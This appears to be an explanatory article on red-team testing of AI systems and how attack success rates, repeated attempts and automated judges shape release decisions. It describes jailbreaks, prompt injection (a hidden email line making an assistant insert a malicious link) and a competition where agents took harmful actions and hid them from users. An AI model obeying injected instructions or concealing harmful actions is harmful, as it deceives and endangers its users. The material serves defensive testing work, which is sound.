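# Red-team and blue-team testing of AI systems: measured attack success as a condition of release

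## What are red teams and blue teams in AI testing?

A red team, made up of people, programs or both, attacks an AI system to find out how it fails. A blue team builds, tunes and operates the system's defences. AI developers test the two teams against each other before releasing a system, and some count the successful attacks and compare the total with a limit they set in advance. A bad result can delay a release, so it matters a lot how the testers chose their attacks and who counted the successes.

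### From war games to image classifiers

The colours come from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The US military was using the phrase "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

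Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes the mature form, in which a red team emulates an adversary, a blue team defends over a significant period in realistic conditions, and a neutral "white team" referees. In this definition, the red team aims to improve the defence by showing what successful attacks do and which defences work. The referee is just as important in AI testing, where someone has to decide whether an attack succeeded.

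Machine learning researchers had their own line of work on attacks, and they counted successes early on. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that tiny changes to an image, hard for a person to see, could make a network misclassify it. One small network read every handwritten digit in its training set correctly, but none after alterations averaging about 6% of the brightness scale. Random noise more than ten times as strong left the digits hardly readable to people, yet the network still read about half of them correctly. The errors therefore depended much more on which changes were made than on their size.

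A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, ran something close to a full round of attack and defence. The attack could change each pixel by at most a quarter of the brightness scale, which leaves a digit easy for a person to read. Their network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they trained a network of the same kind on both altered and clean images and attacked again, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped (the error rate was 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another), so the gain came from training on the attack itself. The error rate on unaltered digits also fell slightly. The new network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the altered digits it misread.

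The experiment on handwritten digits already had most of the steps of later practice: it limited the attacker, counted the errors, added a defence and counted again. Nobody had set an acceptable error rate beforehand, but an experiment on digits hardly needed one. The weakness has persisted, and theorists were still studying it in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

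Organised red teams for AI came a few years after these experiments. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red-team exercises for AI and asked whether they could find most serious weaknesses or whether there were too many places to attack. Microsoft set up its AI red team in the same year. The team at first looked for conventional security holes and ways to fool classifiers, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. A US executive order of 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The government has since rescinded that order. What counts as red teaming "remains fuzzy", according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical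 problem* (2024).

### Five terms and a car dealership

*AI security testing*, a guide from the software-security community OWASP AI Exchange, gives the example of a car dealership that doesn't want its website chatbot to quote prices, because a customer might try to hold the dealership to them. This harmless example can illustrate all the basic terms.

A **safeguard** is any defence against misuse or attack, such as training the chatbot to decline price questions or closing the account of a visitor who keeps trying. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, sorts safeguards by where they act. System safeguards stop a person who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards keep the person out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as attacks change.

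A **classifier**, in this setting, is a separate model that flags or blocks harmful requests or outputs. The dealership could run one that reads every reply before the customer sees it and holds back any reply with a price in it. (The image networks of 2013 were classifiers too. They sorted pictures into digits or animals, where this one sorts text into "allow" and "block".)

A **jailbreak** is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. For example, a customer might ask a chatbot that isn't allowed to reveal car prices for a short story about a car salesman, and get a story in which the salesman states the real price of a real car. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, which makes it far more worrying than one that works only once.

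In **prompt injection**, the attacker hides instructions in material that the AI system reads, so the user need not be malicious. For example, a customer review might contain an invisible line instructing a chatbot to answer everything in rhyme. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a more harmful example, in which a scammer emails someone whose AI assistant summarises their inbox and includes hidden text instructing the assistant to put a malicious link in the summary. The attack works because language models have difficulty separating their instructions from the data they are working on. The OWASP guide uses the term more broadly, counting jailbreaks as prompt injection too and calling the hidden kind "indirect".

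**Over-blocking** is the opposite failure. The dealership's classifier blocks a reply saying that parking costs two euros an hour because it contains a price. The over-blocking rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard refuses or blocks. A blue team can reduce successful attacks to zero by blocking everything, so a count of successful attacks means little without the over-blocking rate.

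### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Much red teaming aims to find just one failure, of any kind. In one Microsoft operation, the team tested a model that takes both text and images. The model usually refused to produce illegal content when the testers asked in text, but it often complied when they laid the same kind of instruction over a picture. This finding was useful even without a measured success rate, because it exposed a gap in the model's safety training.

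It also left something open. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, a team that has found a prompt with a harmful result may still not know how likely that prompt, or one like it, is to work again. Red teaming of the second kind tries to find out. The testers draw up a set of attack goals, attempt each one, and report the share that succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red teaming used to yield mainly qualitative information and that testers increasingly use it to produce such rates. They also stress that the rate is an estimate. Testers care about the particular attacks they ran because those attacks stand in for a larger population that they did not run, much as the patients in a drug trial stand in for later patients. (What exactly goes into the rate, including how many tries each goal gets, is a subject of its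 own.)

Testers need an estimated success rate to tell whether a system meets a pass mark, because a single success, such as a screenshot of one quoted price, doesn't show how often attacks succeed. If the dealership's testers try 200 goals and get a price in six of them, the rate is 3%, which fails a pass mark of 1% but meets one of 5%.

The share of an exploratory red team's attacks that succeed is not a good measure of how vulnerable a model is, because it also depends on which harms the testers chose to try. Feffer and colleagues examined six published exercises and found that some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because those attacks succeeded easily. They cite an Anthropic exercise in which crowdworkers produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks.

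Testers still need to explore a system even when they can measure an attack success rate, because the rate covers only the harms that somebody thought to list. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions used to compare models, measure existing notions of harm, while people exploring a new model may find a harm that has no name yet. Exploration therefore identifies attack goals, and later tests measure how often attacks achieve them.

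Some critics would say that counting successful attacks misses the purpose of red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues object to treating it as a hunt for clever ways to break a model. They want it to be a critical-thinking exercise that starts before anyone builds the system, with the question of whether the problem needs AI. Feffer and colleagues are harsher, and write that red teaming as a catch-all answer to safety worries "verges on security theater". Both complaints have force, but the second is mostly about vagueness, and Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions to settle before testing starts, including the threat model and the threshold of acceptable risk. A pass mark is one way to set that threshold.

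### The test cycle

To make a measured rate a condition of release, a developer has to complete several steps in order. The table shows these steps for the dealership, with invented figures.

| Step | At the dealership | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| State a threat model | A member of the public, with only the chat window, wants a price; success is a reply that prices a specific car | The developer, with the red team's advice |
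| Fix a pass mark | At most 1% of attack goals may succeed; the chatbot may refuse at most 2% of harmless questions | The developer's management |
| Attack | Testers pursue 200 goals, with several tries at each | The red team, in-house or outside |
| Confirm successes | Someone reads the suspect replies and throws out those with no real price in them | A judge: a person, a program or both |
| Adjust defences | Engineers retrain the classifier on the replies it missed | The blue team |
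| Retest | Testers repeat the old attacks and write new ones for the changed chatbot | The red team |
| Decide | The dealership launches the chatbot, delays it or limits who can use it | The developer's management |
| Learn from failures | A customer posts a quoted price online; staff trace the cause and revise the threat model | Both teams |

The threat model comes first because it defines what counts as an attack: who the attackers are, what they want, what they can do and what counts as success. The AI Security Institute suggests deriving it from the company's existing rules. A policy that users may not do something becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing it, and the company specifies which attackers it has in mind. The company still has to set the highest acceptable attack success rate. It has to do this before the attacks begin, because people who have already seen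 a result of 3% can easily persuade themselves that 4% was always the sensible limit.

Red teams vary widely in who does the attacking. Feffer and colleagues found teams of hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at a live event, and language models set to attack other models. NVIDIA, the chip maker, puts security professionals and data scientists on one team. Microsoft's testers rely on software that generates and runs attacks in bulk, since manual testing could not keep up with the number of products. The OWASP guide recommends attacking the system as customers will use it, with its filters on, and running each test more than once, because the same prompt can fail on one try and work on the next.

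Confirming that an attack succeeded is easy when it only means checking whether a reply contains a price, but harder when the material is specialised. Bullwinkel and colleagues used language models to judge simple matters, such as whether a text contains hate speech, but found the models less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity and used human experts for those subjects.

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. Repairs can introduce new vulnerabilities, so one round is rarely enough. For its Phi-3 language models, Microsoft repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it calls break-fix cycles. Some organisations have the two teams work together throughout, an approach called purple teaming.

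The developer decides whether to release a system, and companies have their own procedures for making that decision. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute sketched how a test result might inform such a procedure. In its example, a hypothetical developer estimates how much effort an attacker would need to get past its safeguards, then uses that estimate to justify the decision to deploy. The work continues after release because new jailbreaks keep appearing. The institute asks for regular reassessment, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers safeguards before and after release, then incident response and disclosure. The lessons from an incident inform the next cycle through a post-mortem, a written account of what failed, why, and what changed.

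### Outside testers and governments

In the table, the developer writes the requirement, employs the attackers and makes the decision, which is a weakness. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) argues that the assessment team should be independent of the developers, so that testers can report bad news without fearing for their careers or working relationships. *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, from the US research organisation MITRE, goes further and proposes placing the red team outside any single company or government agency. Most published practice does not go that far. Companies keep their own red teams and bring in outsiders, either to produce evidence (for instance through bug bounties, which pay people for each flaw they report) or to check the evidence the company has gathered.

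Government institutes are outside testers with expertise and official standing but, so far, little power to make companies cooperate. The UK institute described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025 as voluntary collaboration. A year later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. The following month, the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would instead contribute its expertise to shared standards.

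The United States has also chosen a voluntary approach. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. These tests measure what a model can do, which a developer needs to know to judge how much depends on its safeguards. It takes a separate test to measure whether those safeguards would stop a stranger from using the model to hack.

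## What does an attack success rate measure?

The car dealership's rate of 3% is only an estimate of an unknown quantity, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability.

An estimate can be wrong because the testers tried too few goals and had good or bad luck, or because the test measured a different quantity from the one the dealership had in mind. More testing reduces only the first kind of error.

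### How the threat model defines the rate

Testers can estimate how often attacks succeed only after deciding which attacks to consider, against what, and by whose standard. In Chouldechova and colleagues' framework, a threat model specifies the criterion of success, the distribution of attack goals, and the conditions of attack. Testers must also choose how to combine several attempts at a goal into one result. Changing any of these choices changes the quantity being estimated, even if the system stays the same.

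The criterion determines which replies count as successes. It has to be precise, but a precise criterion can still be unrelated to safety, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of counting any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". A sensible criterion can still be strict or lenient. The security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week prompt injection competition in which an attack counted only if the AI agent both performed a harmful action and hid it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. If the firm had counted every harmful action, hidden or not, the rate would have been the same or higher.

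The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often they want it. Most visitors who try to get a price from the dealership's chatbot might ask about the cheapest car, and a few might ask about a rare sports car. A test that weights both requests equally estimates a different average success rate from the one those visitors would produce.

An attack success rate can depend heavily on the test conditions, which include what attackers know, what access they have, how much effort they can spend and which safeguards are running. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time when typed directly into the chat. Attacks hidden in material that the model read while working as an agent succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. VentureBeat found an even wider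 spread in Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. Prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards.

A model has no single attack success rate, and even two one-attempt rates for the same model can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the Gray Swan competition, at 0.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on a benchmark from the same firm. The benchmark used "very strong" attacks, while the competition's rate included every participant's failures.

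### One attempt or many

Despite its name, an attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that work, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. Testers get the one-shot rate by trying each goal once. For the best-of-K rate, they try each goal up to K times and count it as achieved if any attempt works.

The relation between the two is simple for a single goal. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times, or (1 − p)^K. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

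1 − (1 − p)^K.

The table shows how quickly this grows.

| Attempts at the goal (K) | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 32% | 3.8% |

In the p = 1% column, the system and the attack stay the same. The system looks quite safe after one attempt, but the attacker is almost certain to reach the goal within 392 attempts. To keep the probability of at least one success at 1% over 100 attempts, a blue team would have to reduce the chance of success per attempt to about one in 10,000.

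The expected best-of-K rate for a whole test is the average of this expression over all goals, each with its own p. Testers often stop working on a goal once an attempt succeeds, which saves effort without changing the best-of-K rate.

Real attempts may not be independent. If a system always gives the same reply to the same prompt, repeating the prompt a hundred times tells you no more than trying it once. *Depth, Not Breadth (2026)* describes a test close to this, in which the testers sent one fixed prompt per goal 100 times to a model whose settings had removed nearly all randomness. The paper recommends counting the distinct responses to each goal and dividing by the number of attempts. A value near 1 means that nearly every attempt produced a different response. Attempts are also not independent when attackers learn from their failures. Their chance of success may then rise with each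 attempt, so the formula with their initial p will understate the danger.

### Why equal averages can hide different risks

Two chatbots can have the same one-shot rate of 1% on the same 200 goals but very different best-of-100 rates. On the first, two goals succeed every time and the other 198 never do, so the rate is still 1% after a hundred attempts per goal. On the second, every goal has a 1% chance per attempt, so the best-of-100 rate is about 63% if attempts are independent. Under that assumption, any other mixture of goals with the same average falls between these two rates. Repeated attempts raise the success rate only on goals that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

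The Decoder reported that the 4.7% attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attack goal had the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the formula would give about 38% and 99%. The gap at a hundred attempts suggests that many goals were much harder than average, although similar attempts could also have contributed. Putting an average one-shot rate into the formula therefore overestimates the best-of-K rate when goals differ in difficulty.

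The differences can also reverse the ranking of attack methods. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared attack methods on 159 harmful requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another with a single attempt per request, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and the other method on 75.2%.

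Running 1,000 attempts per goal is expensive, so testers would like to predict the result from fewer. Estimating p separately for each goal from, say, 100 attempts and applying the formula to each estimate gives predictions that are too low. A goal with a true p of 0.1% will probably show no successes in 100 attempts. The tester would then record its p as zero and predict that no attempt will ever succeed, even though 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

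Feng and colleagues instead assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and fit the curve to all the goals at once. Under this assumption, the share of goals still not achieved after K attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to K^(−α) once K is large, where α comes from the fit. For example, if 20% of goals have not been achieved after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 10% should remain after 1,000. When they used 100 attempts to predict results at 1,000, their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for the goal-by-goal method. The fit applies to one set of goals, one attack method, one system and one judge, and changing any of them may require a new fit.

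Testers can also run each attack many times to see how success rates vary between attacks. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had a language model write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against the same kind of system. Many of the attacks almost never worked, but another group worked fairly often. Running each attack only once would not have distinguished a weak attack that happened to succeed from a reliable one.

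### A best of 392 against a single try

Researchers have published comparisons of rates with different values of K. Chouldechova and colleagues' main case study is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own attack method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for the old on a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

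The two figures come from different rules for combining responses. For the new method, Huang and colleagues took eight responses under each of 49 model settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring program picked the most promising one, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that response. The old method got one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed about 98% of the time under the first rule and 1% of the time under the second. The new method may still be better, but the difference between 0.89 and 0.31 is no evidence that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count the best of 392 attack versions from the old method, which produces 500 successive versions for each request.

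To find out what the 49 settings contributed, they ran the models again, taking 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the model's choice of words became more random. With more randomness, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but more went from practically no chance to a small one. The average chance per attempt hardly changed, while the small chances added up over 49 attempts.

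Another rerun raises doubts about elaborate attacks in general. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, giving the methods about 50 attempts at each goal but the baseline, the harmful requests without any jailbreak, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 160 requests, unchanged, to one older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each. The best-of-50 rate was 0.83. On that model, the best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 and most had scored below 0.6. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges. The rerun also used a very high temperature (the setting that controls randomness), twice the highest value in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

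Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) later repeated the exercise at an ordinary temperature in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, putting 50 unaltered requests to the same model. None succeeded when they asked once. When they asked each request 100 times, the best-of-100 rate was 100% using a check for stock refusal phrases, 50% using a language model with stricter instructions, and roughly 42% using a person's informal reading. Repetition also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake, but even the lowest figure is far enough from zero that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

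Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the number of attempts. Against the open model Vicuna, a method called rewriting scored 64% and one called DeepInception scored 32%, but rewriting could collect up to 25 responses per goal and DeepInception only one. When each could collect up to five, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The change also reduced rewriting's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. They ran the experiment only once.

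Attempts can differ in their settings as well as by chance, which gives testers more ways to combine them. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one attack method with 36 combinations of settings on 100 goals. On Mistral-7B, the average combination succeeded on about 16% of the goals and the best on 81%, and for every goal at least one combination succeeded. On the more resistant Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 3%, 17% and 43%. A paper could report any of the three as its attack success rate. Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three, and they advise defenders to look at the third. That advice is sound if attackers can try all 36 combinations, though part of the increase comes from making 36 attempts instead of one.

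### Goals that break no rule

Some test sets contain "harmful" requests that a system ought to answer. The 160 requests of Chu and colleagues, ten in each of 16 categories, were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of them succeeded on the first attempt, depending on the model, and up to 94% did in some categories. Either the models' safeguards were very weak or the requests were flawed.

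Chouldechova and colleagues found that one request in the adult content category was about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which any reasonable policy lets a chatbot explain. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. A helpful answer would clearly have broken the policy in one case, seven cases were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Many of the requests were questions about whether the model *could* do a forbidden thing, and answering yes is not the same as doing it. Chu and colleagues had concluded from this category that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models, despite the company's explicit ban. With requests like these, the figure doesn't show how often anyone got the models to violate the ban.

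Such requests set a minimum attack success rate for any chatbot that answers them. If ten of the dealership's 200 goals are questions about opening hours, a chatbot that answers them correctly will score at least 5% and fail a test that allows at most 1%. The blue team could lower the rate by making the chatbot refuse to give the opening hours. The test would count this as an improvement, and only the over-blocking rate would show that the chatbot was now refusing legitimate questions.

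Badly chosen goals can also make a system look safer than it is. *Intent Laundering (2026)* found that public safety test sets overuse blatant wording that models have learned to refuse. People who intend harm have no reason to use such wording, so a low attack success rate on these sets may mainly show that a model recognises it.

Comparisons between kinds of harm have a related weakness. Suppose a model has an attack success rate of 40% for one category and 10% for another. The first set of requests may be easier, which Chouldechova and colleagues liken to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's in another. If both sets were samples of what users ask a released system, the comparison would show which harm occurs more often per harmful request in real use. Nobody has such a sample before release, so testers have to partly guess the distribution of goals.

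### When can two rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing a best-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate fails this condition, just as comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would, however many patients were studied. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures the quantity it is meant to measure. The goals must represent the intended distribution, and the judge must apply the intended criterion.

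Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the test requests, the old test will make that version look safer than it is. A comparison can also be valid when the procedures differ. A test of toxic language in Canada needs different material in English and in French, but it can apply one definition of toxicity to both.

Published figures often fail the first condition. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents on prompt injection. Anthropic gave results for Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on an internal test of known attacks, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A customer can't rank the three companies' models from these documents.

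A pass mark is also compared with a measured rate, so conceptual coherence requires both to refer to the same quantity. The dealership's rule, "at most 1% of attack goals may succeed", is incomplete because its testers make "several tries" at each goal and nobody has said how many. If every goal is equally difficult, attacks on the same chatbot can succeed on 1% of goals with one try each and about 63% with a hundred. The developer therefore has to fix the number of attempts along with the percentage before testing. Otherwise a team under pressure can pass by making fewer attempts. It is just as misleading to use a borrowed figure, such as another company's one-shot rate, as the limit for a best-of-100 test.

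Validity matters even more for a pass mark than for a ranking. If a flaw in the goals adds five percentage points to the rates of two systems, the safer one still has the lower rate, but both will fail a fixed limit of 1%. If the goals are too easy to refuse, both may pass when neither should. A developer could defend using a crude test to compare two versions of a system, but not to decide that a system's rate is low enough for release.

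### What a complete statement contains

A percentage alone leaves out most of what a reader needs. Nguyen and colleagues list the records that would let another team check a rate and repeat the test. The table adapts the main items to the dealership, again with invented details.

| Item | What to state | At the dealership |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, instructions, generation settings and active safeguards | Chatbot version 2.1, temperature 0.8, price classifier on |
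| Goals | Where they came from, how testers selected them, and which rule each would break | 200 ways of asking for the price of a specific car, drawn from past customer questions |
| Attacker's access | What the attacker can see and change, and what help they have | The public chat window only; no view of the chatbot's instructions |
| Attempts | The maximum per goal, when testers stop, and whether they revise failed attacks | Up to 100 per goal, stopping at the first success, with revisions |
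| Judge | Who or what decides, by which criterion, and how often the judge is wrong | A program flags replies with a price; an employee confirms each one |
| Combining rule | Whether the percentage counts attempts or goals, and how it combines attempts and settings | Share of goals with at least one confirmed success in 100 attempts |

The first row matters because one model can have several sets of safeguards, so a rate for "the model" would be ambiguous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations with the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anthropic tests one or the other depending on the question, and states which it used. VentureBeat reported that, for Claude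 Opus 4.6, the attack success rate for the graphical interface after 200 attempts was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Nguyen and colleagues also ask testers to give the unaltered requests as many attempts as the attack gets, so that readers can see what the attack adds beyond repetition. They would like to see the rate at several numbers of attempts, since a single figure doesn't show how fast it rises with more attempts. Two attacks given the same number of attempts may still use different amounts of resources. One may need a second language model to write its prompts, or a lot of computation before the first attempt, and the statement should count that separately.

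All this is much easier if testers keep the result of every attempt. If M attempts at a goal produced k successes, the chance that K of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, K) / C(M, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two successes in 100 attempts, for example, the best-of-10 figure for that goal is 19%. Averaging over the goals gives a best-of-K rate for any K up to M, so two teams that made different numbers of attempts can still compare like with like. Without the records, they have to start again. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code, and they had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

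## How is a successful attack confirmed?

To calculate an attack success rate, a person or a program must judge whether each reply met the criterion. In June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and psychological manipulation, SecurityWeek reported. Such a claim may describe a serious failure of the safeguards, one lucky reply, or a confident text full of mistakes. A red team has to find out which before it counts the attack as a success.

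### From a striking reply to a confirmed finding

The simplest check is to run the attack again, first on the same goal and then on others. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, contrasts a one-off toxic remark with a recipe that keeps producing harmful, accurate information. If the dealership's chatbot quotes a price once and then declines the same question 50 times, the attack succeeded, but its chance of success per attempt is low. Testers should still count it, because best-of-K rates are meant to capture such successes.

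Testers score the model's reply against criteria they wrote before the test. Without written criteria, reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same exchange. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI does this. Scale's graders score the prompt before they read the reply, because the same prompt looks innocent after a harmless reply and malicious after a dangerous one. They also score the conversation as a whole, since attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

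The reply has to bring the attacker closer to doing harm, which Oathout and colleagues measure by what the attacker still has to supply. An attacker who receives an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, but with working code they only have to find a target. The severity of a finding depends on both scores. Scale records a medium finding if a model writes a working scanner for a user who asked to check their own code, and a critical finding if the user named a target.

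Detailed text can still be wrong. Anthropic accounts for this in its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published after it put Fable 5 back into service in the summer of 2026. The scale gives a lower score for capability gain when a technique produces many outputs and only some of them work, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones, and the model was supposed to replace that expertise. Testers can check code by running it on an isolated computer. For chemistry and biology, they mostly depend on specialists who read the reply.

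The last check is whether a weaker tool gives the same result. In its account of redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic described a report that a prompting method had led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Fable 5's safeguards might have been expected to stop this output, but an attacker would have gained little from it. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with the report can repeat the comparison.

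How serious a jailbreak is depends on the date, because the tools available to attackers keep improving. Anthropic's draft scale uses the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. Before any other tool could find Log4Shell, a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, since every scanner detects the flaw, and a zero there makes the whole finding "informational". Other developers may adopt similar scales. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

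However, comparison with weaker tools can excuse too many failures. Oathout and colleagues gave 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to six models. The most permissive, an open-weight model that anyone can download, gave an offensive and usable answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. If testers excluded every success that an open-weight model could match, a closed model's failure count could drop sharply even though its safeguards hadn't changed. It seems better to count these successes and record their severity separately. At the dealership, quoting a price that already appears in a newspaper advertisement does no harm, but the classifier has still missed a price.

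Setting the criteria in advance also limits later arguments. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity.

### How judge errors change the rate

A team of specialists can run all these checks on one alarming reply but not on hundreds of thousands, so large tests use programs as judges. These programs make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes on the measured attack success rate is easy to calculate.

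Suppose that a certain share of replies, the true rate, really are successes. The judge recognises some of them, and the share it recognises is its true-positive rate (100% minus the false-negative rate). The remaining replies are failures, and the judge wrongly counts a share of those as well, its false-positive rate. The measured rate is the sum of the two groups:

expected measured rate = (true-positive rate × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)).

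Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, half the attacks on each system truly succeed, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's replies. The expected measured success rates are 0.60 for the first system and 0.46 for the second. These figures imply that the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. Because the judge's overall accuracy is the same on both, a reader who knew only that it was "80% accurate" would wrongly conclude that the second system was safer.

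Anyone who knows both error rates can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

For the first system this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, and for the second (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. The correction also magnifies errors in the measured rate. Dividing by 0.6 turns an error of three percentage points into one of five, and a worse judge would magnify it further. If a judge flags successes and failures equally often, its flags provide no information about whether attacks succeeded, and the formula divides by zero.

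False positives distort results most when a system is nearly safe, and pass marks tend to be set near that level. If the dealership's judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, a chatbot that never quotes a price will have a measured one-shot rate of about 2% and fail a pass mark of 1%. Misses lower the measured rate. If the judge has no false positives but misses half of the real successes, a chatbot with a true rate of 1.8% will have a measured rate of 0.9% and pass.

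Repeated attempts make false positives a bigger problem. The formula applies to single replies, but a best-of-100 test gives the judge 100 chances to be wrong about each goal. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of failed attempts and its mistakes are independent, the test will record a success on 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, of the goals even if the chatbot resists every attempt. The dealership avoids this by having an employee read every reply that the judge flags. This removes the false positives but not the misses, since nobody reads the replies that the judge didn't flag.

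### Judges that fail on particular systems

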